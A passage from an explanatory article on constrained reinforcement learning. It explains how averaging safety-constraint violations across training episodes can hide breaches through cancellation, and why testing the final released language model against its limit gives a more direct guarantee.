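| Average of positive harm equal to 0 | 0.5 | No |

### Violations that cancel out during training

Averaging can also hide violations across time. A learning algorithm tries a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, one for each training episode, and researchers often judge it by its total violation. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes two ways of adding this up:

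$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{J_C(\pi_k)-d,\,0\}$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected safety cost of the policy in episode $k$. In the first sum, an overcautious episode cancels a violation in another episode. The second sum counts only violations, so a bound on it also bounds the first, but not the other way round.

The two sums can differ widely even in the one-step problem, where the limit allows a failure probability of 75%. Suppose a learner alternates between always giving up, which fails every time, and always trying, which fails half the time. Over 1,000 episodes, the first sum is zero even though half of the learner's policies break the limit, because the episodes below the limit cancel those above it. The second sum counts only the episodes above the limit, so it is $500\times 0.25=125$ and grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

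Primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multiplier in turn, tend to oscillate because the multiplier overshoots in both directions, as the adjustable penalty did in the one-step problem. If the best solution is a mixture of two policies, the learner can swing between them without settling on the mixture. The average over all episodes can approach the best solution even if no single policy does.

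*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* proved good bounds on the stricter sum for methods based on linear programming, but only on the weaker sum for methods based on multipliers. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes this difference to the swings and says the earlier paper left open whether a multiplier method could avoid them. It then gives bounds without cancellation for a multiplier method.

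*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) found the averaging problem in simulations as well. Under the standard methods, violations could keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. Adding a regularisation term to the Lagrangian dampened the swings and prevented this. The cancellation arises only when the objective conflicts with the constraint, because otherwise a policy can easily satisfy both. Unlike the language-model experiments, these simulations show the averaging problem occurring, but it is caused by an unstable learning process rather than an optimal policy that exploits its limit.

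It matters which version of a language model the developer releases, because guarantees for the average policy over training don't cover the final one. Pandit and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't feasible. A developer could save many versions and pick one at random for each conversation, but some users would then get a version that breaks the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the updates so that the last policy converges to an optimal solution. The proof treats the policy as a freely adjustable probability distribution, which is simpler than a neural network.

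Testing the final model is a more direct safeguard. In 2025 experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, Safe RLHF models met average limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed limits of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF models met all five. The researchers trained only one model per limit with each method, so the misses may have had causes other than oscillation. HC-RLHF's held-out test would catch a model that misses its limit whatever the cause, because it measures the version the developer intends to release.
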